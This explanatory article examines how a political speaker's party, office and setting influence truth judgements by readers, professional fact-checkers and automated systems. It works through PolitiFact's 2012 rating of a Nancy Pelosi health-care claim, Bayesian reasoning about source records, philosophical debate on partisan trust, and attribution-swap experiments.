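# How a speaker's party, office and setting affect judgements of truth by people and by automated fact-checkers

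## How is a political claim checked, and what does the checker know about the speaker?

Political fact-checkers compare what politicians and other public figures say with the evidence, and publish a verdict. A *claim* is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. A *verdict* is the rating that a person or a system gives the claim, such as "true" or "mostly false". Journalists check claims professionally, computer programs now check them too, and ordinary readers do a rough version each time they decide whether to believe a politician. Almost all of these people and programs have information about who made the claim, and many also have information about where it was made. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments to find out how much that information changes the verdict. It is harder to determine whether such a change is a mistake or good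 sense.

On 1 July 2012 Nancy Pelosi, then leader of the Democratic minority in the US House of Representatives, defended the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, on the television interview programme "Meet the Press". She said that "everybody will have lower rates, better quality care and better access." Five days later PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that began in 2007, rated the claim False. The rating later became part of LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 PolitiFact ratings for training automated systems, and *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) includes it as an example.

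The printed record has five fields. The speaker is Nancy Pelosi, the context is "on 'Meet the Press'", and the label is False. The justification field holds the closing lines of PolitiFact's article. The statement field holds Pelosi's sentence, preceded by five words she did not say at that point, "Under the health care law". PolitiFact's *Latest False Fact-checks on Nancy Pelosi* leaves those words outside the quotation marks, as an editor's addition for readers who see the sentence on its own, but the dataset puts the whole statement in quotation marks. Beyond these five fields, Wang stored each speaker's party, current job, home state and "credit history", a count of the speaker's past verdicts.

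The name, party, job, state and history are all *speaker cues*, or information about who made a claim. "On 'Meet the Press'" is a *setting cue*, or information about where someone made it, including the occasion (an interview) and the medium (television). A person with no time to read about insurance premiums can still reach a verdict from the cues alone. They might reason that Democrats oversell this law, so the claim is false, or that a party leader has staff to check such things, so it is true. Both are examples of a *source heuristic*, a rule of thumb for judging a claim by its source instead of its content.

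### The steps of a fact-check

Professional checkers use a slower method. They choose a claim, decide what it means, gather evidence and give a verdict. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* compares how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post Fact Checker select claims, research them and rule on them.

Fact-checkers must first choose which claims to check, because they cannot check everything. According to Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, the staff ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it might leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would hear it and wonder if it was true. None of these questions mentions the speaker, but significance and repetition depend heavily on who is talking. A remark by a party leader on national television reaches more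 people than the same remark by a county commissioner. Other policy statements mention speakers directly. Hine (2025), in *'How about a little less Trump?'*, told readers that PolitiFact tries to draw on all sides without keeping count, but more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* singles out party leaders for close attention. *True or false*, an analysis from the Reynolds Journalism Institute (RJI) in Missouri, found that the five people PolitiFact had checked most often by February 2017 were Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Mitt Romney and John McCain, all of them presidential nominees.

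Party helped to put Pelosi's sentence on the list too. PolitiFact had already examined Republican allegations that the law would drive up premiums for most people, and had rated them False. As Greenberg (2012), in *Nancy Pelosi says 'everybody' will get more and pay less*, explained, her sentence gave the site a chance to assess the opposite point. That is a sensible reason for picking a claim, and it leaves open what the rating should be. It does mean that the claims on file are no random sample of what politicians say, so a speaker's tally of False ratings reflects the editors' choices as well as the speaker's accuracy. (Whether those choices, or the ratings, are fair to both parties is in dispute.)

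Then the checker has to settle what the claim means. Under PolitiFact's principles, as Adair set them out, the checker should consider both the exact words and the full context: what came before and after, the question that prompted the remark, and the point the person was trying to make. The words and the context can support different ratings. In 2012 PolitiFact rated Mostly True a remark by the Republican senator Marco Rubio that a majority of Americans are conservatives, then lowered it to Half True after readers objected. The argument was over whether to judge the literal statement or the underlying point, according to the editor's note in Mediaite's *PolitiFact Re-Evaluates Marco Rubio Ruling, Changes 'Mostly True' To 'Half True'* (2012).

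The verdict on Pelosi's claim rested almost entirely on Greenberg's reading of "everybody" as every person. A more generous checker might have taken the word as ordinary political exaggeration for "most people", and PolitiFact's own principles allow some licence for hyperbole in speeches. This allowance is one of the few parts of the procedure where the setting could affect the outcome, since listeners expect more exaggeration at a rally than in an interview.

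*PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) lists seven steps for gathering evidence, starting with contacting the speaker or a spokesperson to ask for the basis of the claim. The checker then consults earlier fact-checks, web searches, specialist databases, experts with differing views, and books, and finally considers what else to look at. The burden of proof lies with whoever made the claim. If the claim comes from an anonymous viral image, there is nobody to contact, so the checker looks for a citation or fine print in the image itself. A known speaker therefore gets a chance to support the claim that an unknown one does not, and may give the checker the best evidence for or against it.

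Pelosi's office pointed Greenberg to an analysis by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan body that makes projections for Congress. The office highlighted its projection that premiums would fall by 7 to 10 percent for people who buy insurance on their own and by 1 to 4 percent in the small-group market, with little change in large groups. Greenberg found two problems with the figures. They were averages, which can fall while some people's bills rise. They were also based on people buying the same kind of coverage as before, whereas the CBO expected many to choose better, more expensive policies. The CBO estimated that premiums would rise for 17 percent of insured people, by about 10 percent on average. Subsidies would more than cover the increase for over half of them, leaving roughly 8 percent of insured people paying more. A study for Minnesota similarly found that the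 great majority would spend less and about 100,000 people would pay more.

Greenberg also reported the experts' affiliations. One came from the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the law. Another, the economist Jonathan Gruber, worked on the Minnesota study and had been a paid consultant to the Obama administration. Readers thus received source cues about the experts as well as about Pelosi.

All of this evidence concerned the future. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, put predictions and opinions outside the scope of fact-checking in its account of Adair's method. Pelosi's sentence was a prediction, and Gruber himself told PolitiFact that accurate forecasts were very difficult. Greenberg could still check the sentence because it made a claim about "everybody". To contradict it, he needed only forecasts in which somebody lost out, and every analysis he found predicted that some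 people would.

The verdict itself is a group decision. The writer recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors settles it. They choose from six, which together make up what PolitiFact calls the Truth-O-Meter:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or further information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but lacking important details or misleading about context |
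| Mostly False | Some truth in it, but critical facts ignored that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

The fourth rating used to be "Barely True". Adair (2011), in *A change in the meter*, announced the new name after readers complained that the old one overemphasized the word "true", but the definition did not change. LIAR keeps the older label, "barely-true", which can confuse readers who compare the dataset with the site. The scale is otherwise the same, and PolitiFact's *Jon Ossoff* page still listed the six ratings in the same order in June 2026.

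Pelosi's rating of False is defensible on a literal reading. But a claim that held for most people and failed for a minority also fits the definition of Mostly False rather well. Pelosi had also promised better care and better access, and the article deals almost entirely with premiums, although the principles tell checkers to look at each part of a compound statement. Editors acting in good faith could have chosen Mostly False, which is one step higher. Knowledge of the speaker could influence a choice this close, and the editors know who the speaker is because the article they are rating names her.

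PolitiFact has told readers that it is not concerned with which party an inaccurate statement comes from or who makes it. In one well-known case, however, what the speaker knew affected the rating. In July 2016 PolitiFact changed its rating of a claim by Hillary Clinton about classified e-mails to False, after FBI director James Comey announced what investigators had found. PolitiFact normally judges a statement on the information available at the time. Its journalists had not had Comey's information, but Clinton had, so they made an exception, as iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check* reported. Clinton's knowledge bears on whether she spoke honestly and which evidence a checker may fairly hold against her, but not on what was in the e-mails. A commentator who had made the same claim without access to the e-mails might well have kept the earlier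 rating.

Each verdict also becomes a cue for judging the speaker's next claim. PolitiFact keeps a scorecard for every speaker it has rated, though not for parties, and readers can open it by clicking on the speaker's name. Pelosi's page lists three False ratings from before the health care claim.

### Understanding a claim and judging it

Some claims are incomplete until the checker knows who is speaking. "I voted against it" is true of some legislators and false of others, so the checker needs a name to look up the vote. To check "My state ranks first," the checker needs to know which state the speaker means. When John Kitzhaber, the governor of Oregon, said in a 2014 debate that his state was the most trade-dependent in the nation, PolitiFact printed the word "Oregon" outside the quotation marks, just as it had added the health care law to Pelosi's sentence. Once the checker has added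 the name or the state, the claim can be judged on the evidence alone.

Using the speaker to complete a claim is different from using the speaker to judge whether the completed claim is true. In November 2014 PolitiFact rated False Pelosi's statement that she did not know who Jonathan Gruber was, though his work had figured in the 2012 check. Facts about Pelosi are the proper evidence for that claim. If a Republican senator said the same words, the claim would be about the senator, and a different verdict could be correct. Pelosi's health care sentence, once the name of the law is filled in, makes the same prediction whoever says it, and the CBO's figures are the same too. An *attribution swap* is an experiment that keeps the wording of a claim fixed and changes only the speaker or setting named with it. The health care sentence would suit such an experiment, but the Gruber sentence would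 not, because changing the speaker changes what it claims.

Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, asked three language models to pick out the factual claims in speeches by US governors. All three got the same 65 sentences wrong, however detailed the instructions, and every one was a claim they had missed, such as "We are finally going to fix the darn roads." Majer and Šnajder attribute this largely to the words "I" and "we", which give a sentence little relevance until the reader knows who is speaking. Adding the governor's name and party raised the score in only two of nine combinations of model and instructions, while adding the sentences just before and after the claim raised it in seven. The models are old, and the task was finding claims, not rating them, but the result suggests that much of what a checker needs to understand a sentence is in the surrounding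 speech.

Understanding a claim and judging it are not fully separate. Adair's rule about the point the person was trying to make requires the checker to consider the speaker, which is reasonable because people mean different things by the same words. But it also allows the checker's opinion of the speaker to affect how they interpret the claim. A checker who likes Pelosi may read "everybody" as "nearly everybody", while one who dislikes her may take it to mean every single person. Both could then weigh the evidence impeccably and still reach different verdicts because of who spoke.

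### Who does the judging

Those who judge political claims differ in how much they have to go on besides cues such as the speaker's party, office and setting. Ordinary readers usually have the sentence, a name and perhaps a setting, and they decide in seconds. Professional fact-checkers have days. Greenberg, for example, consulted the programme's transcript on 2 July, wrote to Gruber on the 3rd, interviewed the Heritage researcher on the 5th and published on the 6th. Crowds are groups of ordinary people, often paid, whose separate ratings an organiser combines into a single verdict. Combining ratings cancels errors that run in opposite directions, such as those of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who each favour their own side, but it does not remove an error that most of the group shares.

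Automated systems are the fourth kind, and they come in two main designs. A *classifier* is a program trained on labelled examples to assign new items to categories. Wang's classifiers were trained on 10,269 PolitiFact records and then assigned one of the six ratings to unseen records, using the words of the statement and, in some versions, the speaker and setting fields. Such a program does not use the CBO's report, so it can learn about truth only from wording and cues. A *language model* is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. It can follow instructions in plain words without labelled examples for the task, and it can give reasons. If it can also search the web, it can look for the CBO's figures much as Greenberg did, but it may also find Greenberg's article, which includes the verdict. A speaker's name can reach this kind of system through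 the user's question, the search terms the model writes, or the pages that come back.

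## When does judging a claim by its speaker become bias?

People learn most of what they know about politics from others, so they have to decide whom to believe. *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust* (Millar, 2023) reviews research on how they decide. The most important properties of a source are its competence (how likely it is to have accurate information) and its benevolence (how far it has the hearer's interests at heart). Even infants prefer guidance from people who have shown relevant expertise, and older children take account of a speaker's past false statements and whether the speaker had an excuse for them. A voter who trusts a senator's figures because that senator has usually been right is judging competence in much the same way.

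The speaker is therefore evidence of a kind. *Partisan bias* is a difference in verdicts that is due to the speaker's party and that no evidence about the claim or the speaker's reliability can justify. To identify it, we need to know how much weight a speaker's record deserves. Probability theory gives an exact answer, at least in cases simple enough to quantify.

### How much weight does a speaker's record deserve?

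Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds before considering the evidence can come from the speaker's *base rate*, the share of the speaker's claims that are true.

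Two invented politicians, Adams and Baker, make the same claim. Sixty percent of Adams's claims are true, so the odds that this one is true start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Forty percent of Baker's are true, so the odds for Baker start at about 0.67. A checker then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This raises the odds to 15 for Adams and about 6.7 for Baker, or probabilities of about 94 percent and 87 percent. The gap between the two has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 7. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, the gap would be less than one point.

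The less someone knows about a claim, the more the speaker's name should affect their judgement of it. Someone who has only the sentence and the name is right to take the full 20-point gap into account. Greenberg had the forecasts when he rated Nancy Pelosi's claim about "everybody", so he had almost no need for her record.

In experiments on political opinions, Tappin and Mckay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking alone did not. This is consistent with people using party in place of evidence they lack, though the experiments measured opinions about policies rather than judgements of whether a claim is true.

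A true-or-false verdict also requires a cutoff. Suppose a reader calls a claim true only when its probability is above 90 percent. The reader would then call Adams's claim true but not Baker's, without making a mistake, even though the wording and evidence are the same.

All this assumes that the 60 and 40 percent come from real data, which few people have. PolitiFact's scorecards are a poor source because editors choose which claims to check, which creates *selection bias*. A party label is cruder still, because even if one party's politicians were accurate more often than the other's, the label would add little once a reader knew a particular senator's own record. A loyal Democrat who starts every Democrat at 60 percent and every Republican at 40, without having counted anything, can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be biased.

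### Counting the speaker twice

A checker can easily count the speaker again when weighing the evidence. The starting odds already allow for the difference between Adams and Baker, so a checker who then finds the same document more convincing because it supports Adams counts that difference twice. In the simplest case, the checker multiplies by the speaker's odds a second time. Adams's odds become 1.5 × 1.5 × 10, or 22.5, which is about 96 percent. Baker's become 0.67 × 0.67 × 10, or about 4.4, which is about 82 percent. The gap is 14 points, twice what it should be.

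In practice, trust in a speaker affects which evidence a checker focuses on and how charitably they read it, without anyone doing this calculation. A checker who trusts Pelosi might treat the projected fall in premiums as the CBO's main finding and the rise for some people as a detail. A checker who distrusts her might do the reverse, and both would think they were simply following the evidence.

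The one legitimate reason for letting the speaker affect the weight of evidence is that the speaker supplied it. Pelosi's office, for example, chose which CBO figures to highlight. A politician can usually find a favourable figure whether or not the claim is true, so a figure the politician supplies deserves less weight than one the checker found independently. This reason no longer applies once the checker has read the whole CBO analysis.

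The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group led by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, distinguishes two similar errors. People may fit the likelihood ratio to what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias, or they may fit it to their politics. On new issues where people have no meaningful prior beliefs, confirmation bias gives no reason to expect a split between the parties, but fitting the ratio to their politics does.

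Researchers can look for double counting by asking people how probable a claim is before and after they see the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio they in effect used, which should be 10 for both Adams and Baker. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) used the logarithm of this ratio in two experiments that gave participants identical information about the likely result of the 2024 presidential election and varied only the source. How surprising the information was mattered more than the source's credibility. Some difference between sources would have been reasonable anyway, because the source delivered the evidence.

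*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. This gives little support to a worry in this field that clever people are merely better at defending their side.

### Is it reasonable to trust one's own side?

So far the speaker's record has done the work. The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017), defended something bolder, which is giving extra credit to *co-partisans*, people who support the same party as oneself. Her argument has roughly these steps:

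1. A person's party reflects that person's values.
2. When I learn that someone is a co-partisan, I therefore learn that "she tends to get normative questions right (by my normative lights)". Normative questions are about what is good or what people ought to do.
3. It is reasonable to give more credit to people who tend to get such questions right.
4. Reports of fact depend on values too, because whoever makes them has to decide which facts are important.
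5. It is therefore reasonable to give co-partisans more credit, both on normative questions and on facts that bear on political decisions.

The argument applies equally to Republicans and Democrats. Rini treated party as a guide to facts only in certain domains.

Whether party reflects values is open to doubt. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, objects that people's values are more often an effect of their party than its cause. If so, agreement between co-partisans is not independent evidence that either has judged well. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) cites some evidence for this from the political scientist Matthew Levendusky. In cases where people's party and their position on an issue had stopped matching, he found that they changed the position to fit the party 53 percent of the time and changed the party 28 percent of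 the time. But positions on issues are not quite values, and a person could change position on trade while still caring about the same things.

Worsnip, in *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, objects to the phrase "by my normative lights". A racist who believes that black people constantly lie also finds them untrustworthy by his own lights, but that does not make his distrust reasonable. A judgement of someone's reliability needs support from outside one's own opinions. Rini could reply that people can only assess values by their own lights. Even if that is true of values, it hardly applies to facts, which can often be checked.

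The step from values to facts is both the most important for fact-checking and the weakest. Worsnip accepts that values guide which facts people choose to report, but being good at judging which claims would be important if true does not make someone good at judging which claims are true. PolitiFact's editors likewise have to set aside a statement's significance once they move from choosing claims to rating them.

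Millar describes an attempt by Neil Levy, another philosopher, to repair the argument. Levy argues that many factual questions involve values, so a conservative may reasonably suspect that a liberal's commitments interfere with assessing the evidence on climate change. A speaker's benevolence also matters, since people who share our values have less reason to exploit us. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* extends this point, arguing that the more polarised a topic is, the more the other side has to gain by misleading people, and the more sense it makes to discount what it says.

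Millar has two answers. The first is that competence can outweigh benevolence. A conservative may think that Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became the public face of the American response to COVID-19, is biased against Republicans and that the television host Tucker Carlson is on their side, but still know that Fauci has the training to assess a vaccine and Carlson does not. The second is that a speaker cannot easily mislead only opponents in public, because a false statement about a virus misleads supporters just as badly. This argument is good for a national broadcast but weaker for a party rally, where nearly everyone listening is a supporter, though supporters there have more reason for caution.

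In terms of Bayes' rule, the difficulty for Rini is that a speaker's base rate does not change with the listener. If 60 percent of Adams's claims are true, that figure is the same for Democrats and Republicans. If Democrats start with an estimate of 60 percent and Republicans with 40, they cannot both be right, although each group may have done its best with what it had seen. Joshi's *An Epistemic Challenge for Modern Partisanship* makes a related point about whole parties, which disagree on many issues that have no logical connection with one another. Someone justified in always following the party line must think that the other side gets one unrelated issue after another wrong, and it is hard to find a plausible psychological reason why it would.

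Millar takes a middle position that seems about right. If two people are alike in every other sign of competence, it is reasonable to give somewhat more credit to the one from your own party. It is a mistake to give party so much weight that it overrides expertise or a record anyone could look up.

### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

A common objection in logic textbooks to judging a claim by its speaker is that who says something doesn't determine whether it is true. The earth would go round the sun even if only liars said so. Accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and rejecting it because of who said it is a form of that fallacy called *ad hominem*.

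The objection is sound when someone has offered an argument. Jonathan Gruber's consultancy for the Obama administration does not refute the Minnesota study he worked on, and a reader who can inspect the model should check whether its estimates follow from the data and assumptions. But most readers cannot do this and have to take Gruber's word, so his reliability and interests are relevant. It is a fallacy to treat the source as settling the matter, or to keep using it once better evidence is available. Applying Bayes' rule avoids both errors, because a claim from a speaker with a 40 percent base rate of true statements can still reach an 87 percent probability of being true after a single good piece of evidence.

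Professional checkers have further reasons to ignore the speaker's record, even where a reader would be right to use it. Readers take a published verdict as a report of what the evidence shows. If the checker has already marked Baker's claim down for past errors, a reader who knows Baker's record may unknowingly count it twice by marking the claim down again. The verdict also goes on Baker's scorecard, so if past ratings lowered new ones, earlier False ratings could lead to more of them.

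### Why a partisan difference does not prove motivated reasoning

When Democrats believe a claim from a Democrat and Republicans reject it, the natural explanation is that both groups believe what they want to. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, in which a wish for a particular conclusion steers a person's reasoning at the expense of accuracy. Worsnip gives the example of a man who thinks government regulation is inherently wrong. Human-caused climate change is inconvenient for him, so he may come to doubt it, even though his views on regulation are no evidence about the climate.

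However, a person with no such wish could give the same answers. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard experimental designs for this reason. In one, researchers present identical information and say that one party or the other backs it. In the other, they describe a study with identical methods and change only whether its conclusion suits the participant's politics. Both designs isolate motive only if the change affects people's answers through motive alone. But a new party label also changes what participants have grounds to believe about the source's reliability. A new conclusion also changes how well the study fits what they already believed, and it is not irrational to look harder for flaws in a study with an astonishing result.

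Better experiments give people equal reason to trust opposing claims. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asked people to guess a number so that they thought the truth was equally likely to be higher or lower. He then sent them a message saying it was higher or a message saying it was lower. Neither message should surprise them more, so neither gives them more reason to doubt the sender. People still tended to trust the message that moved their beliefs in the direction they preferred.

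Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on another property of Bayes' rule. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so people should reach the same conclusion whether they learn a party's position before or after they read the other evidence. If loyalty affects how they read the evidence, the order should matter, so changing it directly tests whether they count the source twice. The participants read about real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Endorsements from co-partisans moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a good reason did, but had no greater effect when they came first. A second experiment left out parties and had participants argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side after reading the information, those who argued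 in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12 percent.

These results concern support for policies, so they do not apply directly to judgements of whether claims are true. They do suggest that a large party effect can exist without motivated reasoning, and that having to defend a side may do more to produce motivated reasoning than belonging to one.

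Bias, in the sense used here, does not require a motive. A person who sincerely overestimates how often members of their own party are right still gives the party label more weight than it deserves, even if they would be glad to be corrected.

### Measuring bias with an attribution swap

In an attribution swap, the basic tool for measuring the speaker's influence, researchers randomly assign the name each participant sees attached to a statement, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* describes a 2018 version by Hanel and colleagues that used aphorisms. Supporters of a party agreed more with an aphorism when they believed it came from one of their own politicians, and less when they believed it came from a rival. Agreeing with an aphorism is different from judging a claim to be true, though, because evidence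 can rarely prove or disprove an aphorism.

With checkable claims a researcher can ask two separate questions. *Discernment* is how well a judge tells true claims from false ones. *Response bias* is a judge's general readiness to answer "true", whatever the claim. Suppose that participants see 100 true claims and 100 false ones, once under the name of a politician from their own party and once, in a matched group, under the name of a politician from the other. The figures are invented:

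| Party of the named speaker | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment | All claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30 points | 65% |
| The other | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 points | 45% |

Discernment is the difference between the two acceptance rates, and it is 30 points in both rows. The participants are equally good at telling true from false whichever party they think is speaking. They have simply set a lower bar for their own side, which gains them 20 true claims and costs them 20 false ones. They are right about 130 of the 200 claims either way. (Signal detection theory, which psychologists often use for such data, measures discernment on a slightly different scale, and there the two rows come out as nearly equal, not exactly so.)

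Participants accept claims from their own side more readily, whether the claims are true or false. A researcher who looked only at true claims would therefore conclude that participants are better at recognising the truth when their own side tells it, and one who looked only at false claims would conclude that they are more gullible about that side.

Woon (2017), in *Political Lie Detection*, expresses the distinction as a straight line, P = α + βT, where T is how true a statement is and P is how true people think it is. Response bias changes the intercept α, and discernment is the slope β. If T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the rows of the table become two parallel lines, 0.5 + 0.3T and 0.3 + 0.3T. Woon expected moderate reliance on the speaker to produce parallel lines like these, and extreme reliance to flatten them by crowding out what people know. If participants accepted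 75 true and 70 false claims from their own party, against 35 and 30 from the other, the slope would fall from 30 points to 5, and the content of a claim would hardly affect whether they accepted it.

It can be reasonable to set a lower bar for believing a speaker who is usually right. In the example, half the claims are true and both bars give 65 percent correct answers. If 60 percent of a speaker's claims were true, the lower bar would give 68 percent and the higher one 64. If only 40 percent were true, the lower bar would give 62 percent and the higher one 66. In a swap, the researcher assigns the names at random, so they carry no information about which claims are true, but participants don't know that and rely on expectations they already had. The swap therefore shows that the name changed the verdict, but whether it should have depends on the speakers' real records and on what participants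 could have known of them.

One test of bias is whether people stop relying on a speaker's party when they get better evidence of reliability. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants saw repeated messages from sources on their own side and the other, with feedback on which had been right. At first they made more use of messages from their own side, but this preference shrank or even reversed as they learned to follow the reliable source regardless of party. The initial preference therefore looks more like a rule of thumb than a fixed loyalty. However, participants learned less well when the sources' reliability was less certain, and such prompt, clear feedback is rare in politics.

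Motivation alone can still affect how readily people accept a claim. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* (2026). The participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Team members were more likely to accept statements that flattered their team, and random assignment ruled out prior knowledge as the cause. But the statements had no named speakers, so the experiment tested the effect of what people want to hear, which is only part of what a party label conveys.

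### What can spoil a swap

When an experiment attributes a claim to a different speaker, participants have to believe the attribution. In July 2012 hardly anyone would have believed that a Republican leader had said Pelosi's sentence praising the health care law. Anyone who did would have had good reason to take it more seriously, because praise from an opponent of the law is stronger evidence than praise from its champion. Swapping speakers across party lines works best with claims that either side might plausibly make, but party may matter least for those claims.

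The wording must also mean the same thing to participants under both names, which rules out most sentences with "I" or "we". Less obvious changes in meaning do more damage because they are easier to overlook. "Our tax plan helps the middle class" refers to a different plan when the party changes, and participants may also interpret "everybody" differently.

Replacing Pelosi's name with that of an unknown Republican congressman changes the speaker's office, fame, sex and record as well as party, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing speakers of similar standing or showing only a party label. A third group that sees neither a name nor a party label is also useful, because without it researchers cannot tell whether participants favoured their own side or marked down the other. Researchers also need participants from both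 parties to distinguish partisan bias from distrust of the speaker that Democrats and Republicans share.

Finally, participants may already know the claim. Someone who remembers who really said it will know that the name shown is false, and someone who remembers PolitiFact's rating can give the right verdict without judging the claim. Woon showed or withheld the real speakers of PolitiFact claims and left out statements that named parties or other candidates. Three student assistants also rated how much each statement in the last wave sounded like Donald Trump, without seeing the speakers' names. Their ratings were remarkably accurate, so people can sometimes recognise a speaker even when the name is removed. The original verdict may be even harder to hide from a language model trained on published fact-checks.

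## How much does a speaker's party change whether people believe a claim?

*Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) measured how much Americans believed eight statements Donald Trump had made on the campaign trail, four true and four false. The study took place in November 2015, when Trump was one of fourteen candidates for the Republican presidential nomination. Some participants read the statements with his name attached ("Donald Trump said that vaccines cause autism") and others read them without it ("Vaccines cause autism"). They rated each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Nearly 1,800 people took part through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The analysis covered the 1,550 who identified with a party or leaned towards one: 1,015 Democrats, 323 Republicans who were fairly likely to vote for Trump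 and 212 Republicans who were not.

Attaching Trump's name to a statement raised belief among his supporters and lowered it among Democrats, whether the statement was true or false. This looks like response bias, a general shift in how willing each group was to believe what Trump said. Among Republicans who did not support him, his name made no difference to belief in false statements and lowered belief in true ones. If participants had been going by party, his name should have raised these Republicans' belief. Participants seem to have been going by their opinion of Trump himself.

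The effect was real but modest. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, differences in how the groups reacted to the name accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in belief in the false statements and about 3 percent for the true ones. Overall differences between the groups accounted for 13 percent of the variation in belief in the false statements.

Swire and colleagues acknowledge that Democrats could have been sensible to believe a statement less because it came from Trump, since fact-checkers had already found him unusually inaccurate. His supporters would have needed grounds for thinking him more accurate than an anonymous source, which is harder to defend. Both groups were responding to a speaker with the same record, so they cannot both have been right.

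Participants then read a short explanation of why each statement was true or false, citing a non-partisan source such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Belief in the falsehoods dropped substantially in every group, but a week later it had partly recovered. By then people in all three groups were less accurate about statements that carried Trump's name, and even his supporters had come to doubt some of his true statements. Swire and colleagues suggest that people overcorrected for their own bias about Trump, though they did not test this. Forgetting had a larger effect than Trump's name, with the week's delay accounting for 11 percent of the variation in accuracy and the name for 1 percent.

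A second experiment, with 960 people in July 2016, attributed every statement to Trump and varied whether the correction came from Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking site. The source of the correction made little difference, although Republican corrections of his falsehoods worked slightly better than the others. Trump's supporters accepted many of the corrections in both experiments, but those who changed their minds most about his falsehoods were no more likely to stop supporting him.

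### Content or reputation?

An experiment about Trump may reveal little about ordinary politicians. Woon used 70 PolitiFact claims, half from each party, by 28 politicians. Almost 1,200 people rated 20 claims each in three waves during 2016 and 2017. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the real speaker's name, party and office. Because these three details were shown together, the experiment could not separate their effects.

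Even participants who weren't shown the speaker believed claims from their own party's politicians more than claims from the other party's. On a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true), the gap was 0.27 in the first wave and 0.33 in the second. Showing the speaker added 0.26 in both waves, nearly doubling the gap. In the third wave, which used a scale from −3 to 3, showing the speaker added 0.59 to a gap of about 0.35. (Woon's text gives 0.59 for the original gap too, but the coefficients in the table come to 0.35.) Across the three waves, showing the speaker widened the gap by 10 to 13 percent of the scale's length.

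The content of the claim mattered more. Belief was about 0.9 higher on the shorter scale, and 1.5 higher on the longer one, for True claims than for Pants on Fire claims. Showing the speaker did little to weaken that relationship, and it widened the gap between the two parties by roughly the same amount at every rating. Participants were still poor fact-checkers. Across all the groups, they judged 58.5 percent of the claims on the true half of PolitiFact's scale to be true, but also 39.6 percent of those on the false half.

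The gap between the parties in the group that saw no speaker apparently arose because people inferred the speaker's party from the wording. When Woon asked a third group to guess who had made each claim, on average 21 percent named the right person and 56 percent the right party. The gap nearly disappeared once Woon allowed for how Democratic or Republican each claim sounded. Because hiding the name does not completely hide the party, experiments that compare named with anonymous claims will tend to understate how much party matters.

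Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Partisan language in a polarized world*, studied what people infer about a speaker from partisan wording when no party label is given. Their 1,121 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, read statements by fictional people. In the first experiment, as Dolan (2025) describes it in *More biased = more trustworthy?*, the same policy might appear as a plan to "expand voting rights", "reduce election security" or "expand mail-in voting". Participants also read a detailed account of the facts, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. They rated speakers who used their own side's language as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used the other side's. Across both parties combined, participants most trusted speakers who used neutral wording.

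Participants in this research liked language that matched their own view of the event, and they may not have seen it as biased. Reports of the research can nevertheless give the impression that people like bias in a speaker. A politician who talks like a co-partisan can gain trust before anyone has checked a claim, and can then use that trust to make the next claim more believable.

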